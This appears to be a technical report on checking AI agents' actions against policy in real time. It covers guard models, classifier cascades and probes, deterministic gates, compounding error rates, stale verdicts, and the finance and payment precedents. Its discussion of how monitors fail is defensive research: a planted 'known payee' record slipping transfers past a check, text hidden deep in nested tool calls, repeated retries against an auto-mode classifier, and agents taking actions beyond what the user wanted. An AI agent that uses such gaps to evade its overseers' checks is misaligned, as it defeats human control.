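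*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same steady fall in the chance of meeting every instruction, while the success rate for each instruction changed less. For longer lists, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tested 20 models with 10 to 500 instructions. The strongest models' performance held steady at first, then declined more sharply beyond a certain number of instructions.

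SafePyramid tests rule checking directly by having models identify every rule that a conversation violates, usually about six. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a smaller model designed to apply custom policies, identified exactly the right set.

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole rulebook | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | Safeguard, whole rulebook | Safeguard, one rule at a time |
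|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, some with exceptions or extra conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| About 33 such rules, written in invented concepts | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The number of rules can't explain the whole decline, because the longer policies also contain exceptions and unfamiliar concepts. Asking about each rule in a separate call made the smaller model much more accurate when rules depended on each other. But the benchmark had already grouped each rule with the others relevant to it, and the insurer would have to do that grouping itself. For GPT-5.5, separate calls helped with linked rules but slightly hurt with independent ones, so paying for them makes less sense with a strong model and a simple rulebook.

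This test is also stricter than an inline check needs to be. Finding one real violation is enough to block an email, though the agent needs the full list to fix the email in one attempt. Newer models would presumably score higher.

A model may also reach a verdict without properly using the rulebook. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to enforce custom policies. Its accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent when they shuffled the order of the rules, which should make no difference. They also took conversations that violated a policy and deleted the violated rules, so that the right verdict became "safe". The model gave that verdict only 36 per cent of the time. If the insurer withdrew a rule, such a checker might well keep enforcing it.

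Training on varied rulebooks can reduce this problem. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on policies of 1 to 100 rules, including pairs of examples in which the agent did the same thing under different rules. On their own test set, the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the similar-sized model it started from. On DynaBench, a benchmark from another group, it scored 72 per cent, below DynaGuard-8B's 80. An insurer should therefore test a checker on its own rules before relying on a published score.

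### Faster judges

A classifier trained on the rules doesn't need them in its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content to generate a large set of artificial examples, then trains classifiers on them. A check then takes the same time whether the constitution has ten rules or a hundred. This method suits rules that rarely change, since a new rule requires new examples and more training.

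Small trained models can be very quick. The one in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) judged whether an agent had broken a policy in 22.5 milliseconds, with 90.1 per cent accuracy. Most of its errors were missed violations, often of rules with conditions or limits that add up over several actions.

Decision models, which first appeared in September 2026, keep the rules editable. They take a text and a list of questions in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer, without generating text. Rao and Callison-Burch had a decision model called Jev make 5,003 judgements, which took 29 seconds and cost about 6 cents. Three ordinary language models took 30 to 220 times as long and cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four. *Jev-Guard* (2026) uses a decision model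 to review agents' actions. A full review takes about 240 milliseconds, while checking its explicit rules takes 0.01 milliseconds.

Some judgements benefit from reasoning, but reasoning is slow because the model has to generate it token by token. Li and colleagues built LPG, a system that compresses the reasoning into ten internal steps, four to work out what the user intends and six to compare that with the policy. Each step passes a list of numbers to the next instead of producing a word. The model then writes only its verdict and the rules violated.

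On average across two benchmarks, LPG took 748 milliseconds per case and was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model of similar size, took 8,383 milliseconds, about 11 times as long, and was right 71.1 per cent of the time. On the harder benchmark, whose policies had 13.8 rules on average and up to 91, LPG was right only 72.2 per cent of the time.

Part of this advantage comes from training, because LPG had learned from similar examples and the Qwen model had not. Compressing the reasoning into internal steps alone made LPG 4.8 times faster than a version that wrote its reasoning out, and 0.9 percentage points less accurate on the harder benchmark. A version that skipped the internal steps altogether scored 68.1 per cent.

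### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costly check only on the cases that the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per action, the costly one *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *p* of actions goes on to the second, the expected cost per action is

$$E = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

This is less than the cost of running the costly check on everything whenever *c*<sub>1</sub> is less than (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>2</sub>.

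Suppose the insurer's first check takes 25 milliseconds, its second takes 1,200, and the first flags 10 per cent of emails. The average delay per email is 25 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 145 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time for the second check alone. If the first check were more cautious and flagged half of all emails, the average would be 625 milliseconds. In both cases a flagged email waits 1,225 milliseconds, so the cascade shortens the average delay but adds 25 milliseconds to the longest one.

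An email that passes the first check never reaches the second, so a cascade is not sound pruning. The first check therefore has to flag nearly every violation. Its false alarms matter less because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

Rao and Callison-Burch found little sign that a cascade combining decision models with language models is more accurate than either check alone. The best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal thresholds for passing cases on. A second check improves accuracy only if it is right where the first is wrong, but when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

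### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of its classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The version Anthropic announced in January 2026 adds about 1 per cent and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

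*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to a system that used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's reply. A reply can seem harmless until one reads the question, so the researchers switched to a single classifier that reads both together. It was more accurate but took 50 per cent more computation.

Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of the original one. It used about a third of the compute and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. With the original classifier's compute set to 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that total, which matches the share they report. Any further large saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

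The solution was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations (internal numbers) that the guarded model already computes while writing its reply. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe screens all traffic with almost no extra computation and passes on about 5.5 per cent, so the expected computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly the eightfold reduction they report.

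| System | Computation, relative to the original design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

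The fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent exaggerates the new design's improvement. In this comparison the original design refused 0.073 per cent, so the final system refuses about a third less than the original. It refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The saving in computation is much clearer. The last figure for weaknesses is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts.

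The final system also combines the probe's and the classifier's scores for each case it passes on, instead of relying on the classifier alone. This helps because the errors of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, perhaps because the probe draws on different information.

If the insurer's emails produced the same refusal rate, 100,000 emails a day would lead to 50 refusals. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations, so an insurer that rents a model over the internet would normally depend on the developer to run one.

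### Filtering rules first

When a language model has to judge rules one by one, discarding irrelevant rules first can reduce the number of calls. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) does this for computer networks, where a system must check each proposed change against the existing security rules. Before calling the model, it drops every rule that shares no named entity, such as a user group or a service, with the proposed change.

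About 10 per cent of the rules get through, which means an average of 1.1 model checks with 10 rules and 9.8 with 100. Because this share stays constant, the number of checks still grows in proportion to the number of rules. With 100 rules, a decision took between 22 and 107 seconds, depending on the model. If the trend continued, 1,000 rules would take ten times as long.

Speed and accuracy also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 8 seconds to compare a proposal with one rule and missed 19 of 437 conflicts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took 2 seconds and missed 116.

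The filter relies on the argument that two policies with no entity in common can't conflict. One of the paper's examples casts doubt on this. In that example, two rules cover traffic between different pairs of endpoints, but both routes pass through the same device, so a restriction on one also affects the other. A filter that compares only the names in the rules could drop this pair before it reaches the model.

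Like an index, such a filter also can't skip a rule as broad as "do not give misleading advice".

### Does a model belong in an inline check?

Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (March 2026), a design record for its toolkit for governing agents, keeps language models out of the decision to allow or deny an action. The toolkit instead uses written rules and policy languages such as Cedar and Rego, which always give the same verdict for the same input and so can be tested and audited. These checks take less than a millisecond, while guards based on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The checks also don't depend on an outside model being available. Microsoft accepts that nuanced reasoning about text then has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the policies.

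Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, provide evidence of how much plain code can catch. They tested agents in a simulated airline's customer service, where the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even if company policy forbids it. In 78 per cent of the failures, the final records were wrong but no error message had appeared. They added four "gates", short programs that check a proposed change against the database before the change takes effect.

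With the gates, which made no model calls, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but that test was run only once. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking record, so the customer's false information doesn't affect its decision.

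Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 actions, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, only two of them correctly. If someone has written a rule incorrectly, deterministic code makes the same mistake every time. The gates also didn't help in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues point out that the method works only for rules that a program can decide from the request and the current records. It can't resolve ambiguity or interpret the law.

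In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code checks dates, amounts and other recorded facts, and a decision model answers the remaining questions, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation or only enquired about it. The model answers all the questions about an action in one pass, so the cost hardly depends on how many there are. It came to less than a fifth of a cent per task.

In an airline test with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the agent succeeded on 50 per cent of tasks without checks, 57 per cent with the model's questions alone, 68 per cent with code alone and 72 per cent with both. The test had only 50 tasks and one run of each setting, so the gain from adding the model to the code is about two tasks.

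The model seemed more useful in a telecommunications test, where agents often gave up before trying every required step. Checking whether a step has been tried requires looking at the conversation. With the checks in place, all eight agents did better, and the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5 to 80.7 per cent. But the improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

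Microsoft's case is strongest for rules about recorded facts, where code is faster, cheaper and, in these tests, more effective. For rules about meaning, no code replaces the model, so leaving it out doesn't make the check more reliable. The shuffling experiment shows that reproducibility is a real concern, but a company can reduce the problem by fixing the model version and the order of the rules. Speed also matters less for an agent that already spends several seconds on each turn.

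It is sensible to let the model block actions that the code allows, but not override the code's refusals. *Think Before You Act* is less strict. After two rejected attempts to change a record, its system carries out the third without checking it. The insurer could instead make the code's refusals final and have the code verify whatever it can, such as whether a sum quoted in an email matches the customer's policy. The model would then judge only whether the customer is likely to misunderstand the reply.

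## How do the errors of approximate checks add up?

The insurer's checker can go wrong before an email reaches the language model, when the model misclassifies it, or after the model classifies it correctly. A shortcut at any of five steps can cause a miss or a false alarm.

| Step | Error that lets a file out | Error that blocks a file needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the rule | The coded rule covers attachments but not links. | The coded rule covers internal emails too. |
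| Selecting the applicable rules | The index leaves out the privacy rule. | The index leaves out the consent exception. |
| Reading the facts | A record wrongly shows consent. | The consent is in a chat that the checker doesn't read. |
| Judging | The model accepts an approval meant for another file. | The model mistakes a price list for a medical record. |
| Reusing an old verdict | The customer has since withdrawn consent. | The customer has since given consent. |

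Language models often make mistakes when they turn a written policy into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model do this for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Simple automatic tests found defects in 37 per cent of the airline's draft rules and 13 per cent of the shop's that would have kept them from working. One draft rule blocked every action, including the lookups that authenticate customers, until the agent had authenticated the customer.

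Selection can be much worse. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, agents opened on average only 29.3 per cent of the policies that a case required. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in reading facts. The paper's own software identified approvals by looking for certain words in tool names, and one of these, "ack", short for "acknowledge", matched unrelated tools for the messaging program Slack.

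Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may act without asking the user. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier, narrower approval as consent to the action.

### Erring in one direction

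An insurer that can choose which way a checking step errs can rule out missed violations by accepting more false alarms. With this method, called one-sided approximation, the checker is certain to block every violation but may also block compliant actions.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) presents a firewall for agents' tool calls that uses this method against hidden text. The firewall scans each call for 22 suspicious patterns. An attacker could bury text deep inside nested data, so the firewall searches 32 levels down and flags any call that goes deeper. It therefore flagged an attack 50 levels down without reading it.

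The safe assumption about an uncertain fact depends on the fact's role in the rule. For example, a checker that is unsure should assume that a file is medical and that the customer has not consented.

One-sided approximation doesn't work when blocking can break a rule, as with the duty to send a customer's file within 30 days. It also doesn't work for most judgements of meaning, because nobody can define a set of emails, other than all emails, that is certain to include every misleading one. Telling a model to be cautious makes misses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic instructs the first stage of its classifier to err towards blocking, but that stage still missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions. The second stage, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

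False alarms can also become too frequent when many facts are missing. In their October 2026 study, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five generic rules, such as a ban on deleting anything without prior approval. At least one rule fired in 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3 per cent of benign runs (36 of 123, 95 per cent interval 22 to 38 per cent). The recordings came from AgentDojo, where the user gives one instruction at the start and can't approve anything later. The monitor found no approvals, so it flagged every action of a risky type. The study ran no agents, so the figures don't show how many tasks would have failed.

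A more specific rule did better by flagging a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's records. Alarms on benign banking runs fell from 44 to 24 per cent, though detection also fell, from 79 to 70 per cent. But this rule is one-sided only if attackers can't write to the records. A single planted line naming the attacker as a known payee got 94 per cent of the flagged transfers past it. When the monitor counted only answers to the agent's own lookups as records, the planted line stopped working and detection stayed the same.

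### From one rule to a thousand

Where errors can go both ways, the insurer has to calculate how they combine. Suppose that rule selection finds 98 per cent of the relevant rules, and that the judge catches 95 per cent of the violations shown to it. If each violation breaks one rule, the checker catches

$$0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$$

or 93.1 per cent of violations. Each further step lowers the result. Five independent steps that are each right 98 per cent of the time would catch 90.4 per cent.

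False alarms add up faster because every rule the checker tests can raise one. If each of *n* rules wrongly flags a compliant action with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the share of compliant actions blocked is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If 1,000 rules each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and their errors are independent, the checks will wrongly block 63 per cent of compliant actions. Keeping that share to 1 per cent requires each rule to raise only about one false alarm in 100,000 compliant actions. Skipping irrelevant rules reduces false alarms as well as saving time. If sound pruning leaves 20 rules to test, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per rule blocks only 2 per cent of compliant actions.

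### Errors that coincide

Errors are rarely independent. An oddly worded email may confuse both the rule selector and the judge, or set off ten similar rules at once. The table shows how much these correlations can matter. Its first row assumes that the judge's 95 per cent was measured on all kinds of violations. If it was measured only on violations that the selector passed on, the 93.1 per cent figure is exact even if the errors are correlated.

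| Case | Independent errors | Errors coincide as much as possible | Errors coincide as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught by selection (98%) followed by a judge (95%) | 93.1% | 95% | 93% |
| Violations caught when either of two judges (95% each) can block | 99.75% | 95% | 100% |
| Compliant actions blocked by 1,000 rules (0.1% false alarms each) | 63% | 0.1% | 100% |

For steps in sequence, correlation between errors slightly improves the result, because a violation that two steps miss counts only once. Correlation affects false alarms far more. The target of one false alarm in 100,000 per rule is still safe, because 1,000 rules at that rate can block at most 1 per cent of compliant actions, however their errors overlap.

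Correlation does the most harm when a second judge serves as a backup. If two judges each miss a share *p* of violations and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56. If two judges with that correlation each missed 5 per cent of violations, 2.9 per cent of violations would get past both, about 12 times the 0.25 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

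Adding more judges helps only so much. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent votes *n* correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

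The main panel of ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models made many more errors. For rules about recorded facts, a check in ordinary code is probably a better backup than another model.

### Over a whole session

A low false-alarm rate per action can still make a false alarm likely over a session. Aegis raised six false alarms on 500 benign tool calls, a rate of 1.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent calls would be 1 − 0.988<sup>100</sup>, or about 70 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only six alarms. The 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 per cent, which gives a chance of 42 to 93 per cent for the session.

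But all six false alarms came from the same pattern, which flagged legitimate database queries containing "OR" as attacks. Suppose only one session in ten uses such queries, and they make up 12 per cent of its calls. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1.2 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of sessions have a false alarm, and those sessions have 12 on average. An exception for one database tool could remove nearly all of these alarms.

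*DreamGuard* (2026) avoids the problem of independence by setting its alarm threshold for whole sessions. It takes the highest risk score from each safe session in a test set, then picks a threshold that only an agreed share of these scores exceeds. With 100 safe sessions and a limit of 5 per cent, about five scores would exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms in sessions similar to the tested ones, but it does not limit misses.

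The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per call, a third of sessions with 100 independent calls would have at least one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that one team at the software company Gusto found blocks, including justified ones, in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions. This figure may be lower because the team's sessions are shorter than 100 calls, or because its false alarms cluster in a few sessions.

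Retries also give a violation more chances to get through. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would succeed before the stop 43 per cent of the time. Similar attempts tend to get the same verdict, so the real figure should lie between 17 and 43 per cent.

When violations are rare, most alerts are false even if the checker is good. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model judge that caught 95.4 per cent of violations and flagged 5.6 per cent of everything else. Violations made up 8.1 per cent of its test set, so about 60 per cent of the alerts were right. At the same error rates, if one in 1,000 of the insurer's actions were a violation, fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts would be right.

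### Verdicts that go out of date

A correct verdict can become wrong before the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information that could have changed since an earlier step read it. In one environment, the average gap between the two steps was 1.7 seconds, and merging them into one tool call cut it to 0.07 seconds.

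If one customer in 1,000 withdraws consent each day, about one stored verdict in 2,000 will be wrong after 12 hours, but only about one in 50 million after 1.7 seconds. But an attacker can time a change to fall within even a short gap.

The checker can test again at the last moment, but then it needs to know which changes matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, September 2026) compares ways of doing this across 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. The study was later extended to a working database. Between the agent's reading and its action, another program made either a harmful or a harmless change. For example, an agent might be about to release a dataset that had passed validation. A harmful change makes the dataset fail validation, while a harmless one alters an audit number in the same record or adds a note elsewhere.

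| The guard blocks if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Harmful changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0% |
| The rule's conditions no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

The test gave each guard 1,600 harmless and 1,600 harmful changes. The 80 per cent rate of needless blocks reflects the choice of harmless changes, 1,280 of which affected the record itself. A business whose records rarely change for trivial reasons would have fewer needless blocks.

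The first two guards err in only one direction, at least for the changes they can detect. The third is exact if someone has listed every condition that matters. When the researchers added five dangers outside the listed conditions, such as an expired approval, the third guard let all five through, while the other two each stopped three.

The third guard also has to test the conditions as part of the database write. When the software tested them first and wrote afterwards, every harmful change timed to fall between the two steps got through. When it read permissions from an outdated copy, it allowed every action whose permission someone had just withdrawn. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) similarly found, in its tests of policy changes, that relying on a stored copy of the policy led to a violation of the current one in half of the evaluations.

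Retesting every condition after every change can be slow. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each decision to what it depends on and retests only what a change affects. With 4,093 recorded readings, this took 9.3 microseconds, compared with 2,596 for retesting everything. But when the researchers deleted 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the critical links at random, the system allowed 0.95, 5.05 or 9.97 per cent of unsafe actions. If it is unclear what a decision depended on, the system can link it to everything the agent read. This requires more retesting but prevents missing links from letting unsafe actions through.

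### Measuring misses

A missed violation looks like any other allowed action in the logs. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the shares of actions a guard allows and blocks are not error rates. Estimating error rates requires examples with known answers or an independent judgement of a sample.

The insurer can draw a random sample of the actions its checker allowed and run the full check on each one, with every rule, fresh facts and no stored verdicts. If a share *p* of allowed actions are misses, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.1 per cent, this chance falls to 5 per cent at

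$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

If an approximate check misses nothing in about 3,000 cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. If it misses one, the same bound requires about 4,700 cases. With 1,000 rules that each take half a second of a language model's time, running the full check on 3,000 cases takes 417 machine-hours. Running it on 100,000 emails a day would take almost 14,000 machine-hours daily.

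This bound means little when violations are rare. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, a checker that catches nothing also has a miss rate of 0.1 per cent of all actions. To show that the checker catches at least 95 per cent of violations, the insurer needs a sample of 59 violations, and the checker must catch all of them. With one violation per 1,000 actions, the insurer would have to examine about 59,000 random actions to find that many.

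Planting violations is faster. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task in which one permission request contained a dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same ones. However, planted violations may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but even if future attacks were just like those, this result would only show that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of them.

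The full check can also miss the same violations as the checker. If both use the same language model, a violation that the model misreads will count as clean, so people should review part of the sample. The sample should also come from many sessions. If errors within a session have a correlation of 0.1, by the formula for correlated judges, 3,000 emails from 30 sessions of 100 provide only as much information as about 275 independent emails.

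## What happens when a check cannot finish before the action is due?

An inline check may have only seconds to finish, whereas an audit of past emails can run for hours. Suppose a flood forces a customer out of their home at night, and the insurer's agent finds the last hotel room nearby. An employee needs 20 minutes to confirm that the policy covers hotels, and someone else may book the room by then. The insurer has five main options when a check can't finish in time.

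| What the system does | What this requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks or holds the action | Waiting does little harm. | An email with a medical file waits for approval. |
| Allows it | Violations are rare and cheap, and nobody can slow the check on purpose. | The agent searches public web pages. |
| Takes a safe fallback action | Someone has approved the alternative in advance, and it is always available. | The agent gives the customer an emergency phone number. |
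| Acts provisionally and undoes it if the check fails | Someone can restore the earlier state. | The agent books a refundable room. |
| Acts now and audits later | Money can repair the harm, and the audit comes before the harm has grown. | The agent pays a 20-euro taxi bill. |

Engineers call a checker fail-closed if it blocks when it has no verdict in time, and fail-open if it allows.

### Comparing harm with delay

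Let *p* be the chance that the action is a violation, given what the checker knows when time runs out. Let *L* be the loss from a violation after the company has undone what it can, including the cost of undoing it. Let *D* be the cost of making a compliant action wait for the verdict. If the finished check is always right, acting first costs *pL* on average. Waiting costs (1 − *p*)*D*, because delaying a violation costs nothing. The company should therefore act first if

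$$pL < (1-p)D$$

If the opportunity disappears before the verdict arrives, *D* is the whole value of the action.

For the refundable hotel room, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the policy doesn't cover it, cancelling would take 10 euros of staff time, and the risk of losing the room is worth 30 euros. Booking now costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 euros on average, and waiting costs 0.95 × 30 = 28.50 euros, so the agent should book. It should also book if the room is non-refundable and costs 150 euros, since the expected loss is then 0.05 × 150 = 7.50 euros. An irreversible action can therefore be worth taking unchecked if the possible loss is small.

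Suppose the agent is about to email a medical file to an outside address. Nobody can retrieve the file afterwards, and a wrongful disclosure might cost 50,000 euros. If one such email in 1,000 is a violation, sending it unchecked costs 50 euros on average. Waiting a minute for the check might cost 10 cents, so the agent should wait unless fewer than about one such email in 500,000 is a violation.

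The estimate of *p* must come from actions whose checks time out, which may include a much higher share of violations than actions in general. Suppose one email in 1,000 is a violation, and 1 per cent of compliant emails time out. If attackers attach huge files to slow the check, half of the violations might time out. Almost 5 per cent of the emails that time out would then be violations, about 48 times the overall rate.

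The loss *L* also has to include the losses from repeated errors. A software error that produces one bad action may produce thousands more before anybody notices, so a small loss per action does not justify leaving a fast system unchecked.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Finance has long dealt with this problem, and an industry known as regulatory technology, or RegTech, sells software that automates compliance. In the United States, a broker that sends orders to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule to end "naked" access, in which customers traded through a broker's connection without passing the broker's checks. The SEC's release explaining the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), cites an estimate that such access made up 38 per cent of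 daily US share trading.

The rule requires brokers to run certain checks before an order enters the market. All of them can work from information that the broker has prepared in advance:

| Check before the order | What the broker needs |
|---|---|
| The price and size are within limits. | The order, the limits and a current market price |
| The order is not an accidental duplicate. | A record of recent orders |
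| The customer's total exposure stays within its credit limit. | A running total |
| The customer may trade this security, and trading has not been halted. | Current lists |
| For a short sale, the seller can obtain the shares to deliver. | An arrangement to borrow them, or good reason to expect that they will be available |

Surveillance for fraud and manipulation can happen after the trade. It often depends on a pattern across many trades, or on what a trader intended, so it would be hard to finish beforehand. Brokers must send execution reports to their surveillance staff immediately, but the staff only have to examine them "in a timely fashion".

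Some firms wanted to check the credit limit after trades too. One proposed counting only executed trades, so that the broker would stop a customer after they had passed the limit. The SEC rejected this because a fast trader can build up a large exposure very quickly. Brokers must count orders when they enter them, but may discount orders that are unlikely to execute if they have a reasonable model for estimating that likelihood.

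A broker connected to several exchanges would need to keep one total up to date across all of them. The SEC allows a simpler method, which is another one-sided approximation. If a customer's limit is $1 million and the broker offers access to five exchanges, it can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each. The total can then never exceed $1 million, and the broker can check an order at one exchange without waiting for data from the others. But a customer with no other orders can't place one for $250,000, because the broker may not transfer unused credit between exchanges.

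The SEC accepted that the checks would add latency, reduce the volume of offers in the market and raise trading costs, but judged that the protection justified these effects. Under the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may use manual checks only for an order that involves no electronic system before execution, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and trades in person.

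### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, was the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician forgot to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, a new type of order activated that function. The function no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

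Knight's router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. It paid another $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC's press release on the case (SEC, 2013).

Knight had checks, but most came before the router, where the orders were still correct. The SEC found no adequate check at the last point before the market, such as one comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. One price limit covered the router's orders, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

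Many of the unwanted positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to the system that sent orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, long and short combined. If these had built up evenly in that account, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Comparing a running total with a fixed number would have been enough to stop the router.

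Knight relied on people to notice problems after the trades were made. Its monitoring tool raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. Staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same error.

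An audit after the action can limit harm only if a person or program can stop the system before the harm grows too large. If a system was losing $10 million a minute, even a team that found the fault in five minutes would have been too late to prevent a $50 million loss.

Gaps in inline checks have persisted. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists firms that excluded some order types from their price checks, including certain closing-auction orders.

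### Ten seconds for a payment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the Instant Payments Regulation, now requires banks in the euro area to complete an instant transfer within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. The payer's bank first debits or reserves the money and sends the payment on. If the payee's bank doesn't confirm within ten seconds that the payee has the money, the payer's bank must immediately restore the account. The debit is therefore provisional, and the payer's bank can easily undo it because it controls the account.

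Sanctions checks are harder to finish in ten seconds. EU law freezes the assets of listed people and organisations and forbids anyone to make funds available to them. Banks used to enforce this by comparing each transfer's payer and payee with the names on the lists. This flagged a very large number of transfers, because many innocent people have names similar to a listed one. An employee could clear a false match, but not in ten seconds, so banks failed closed and rejected the flagged transfers, even though nearly all the people they blocked had done nothing wrong.

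The regulation separates this check from individual payments. Each bank must screen its own customers immediately after a new listing takes effect, and at least once every calendar day. During an instant transfer, neither bank may screen the payer or payee against these lists again. A false match now leads to one investigation of the customer instead of an alarm at every transfer, and no payment has to wait for the result.

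The stored result can go out of date, which is one of the risks the law allows. Suppose a bank needs an hour to screen all its customers after a new listing. A newly listed customer whom the bank screens last could send money for most of that hour, and each transfer would be complete within ten seconds. Screening every payment instead would shorten this gap to the time the bank needs to load the new list.

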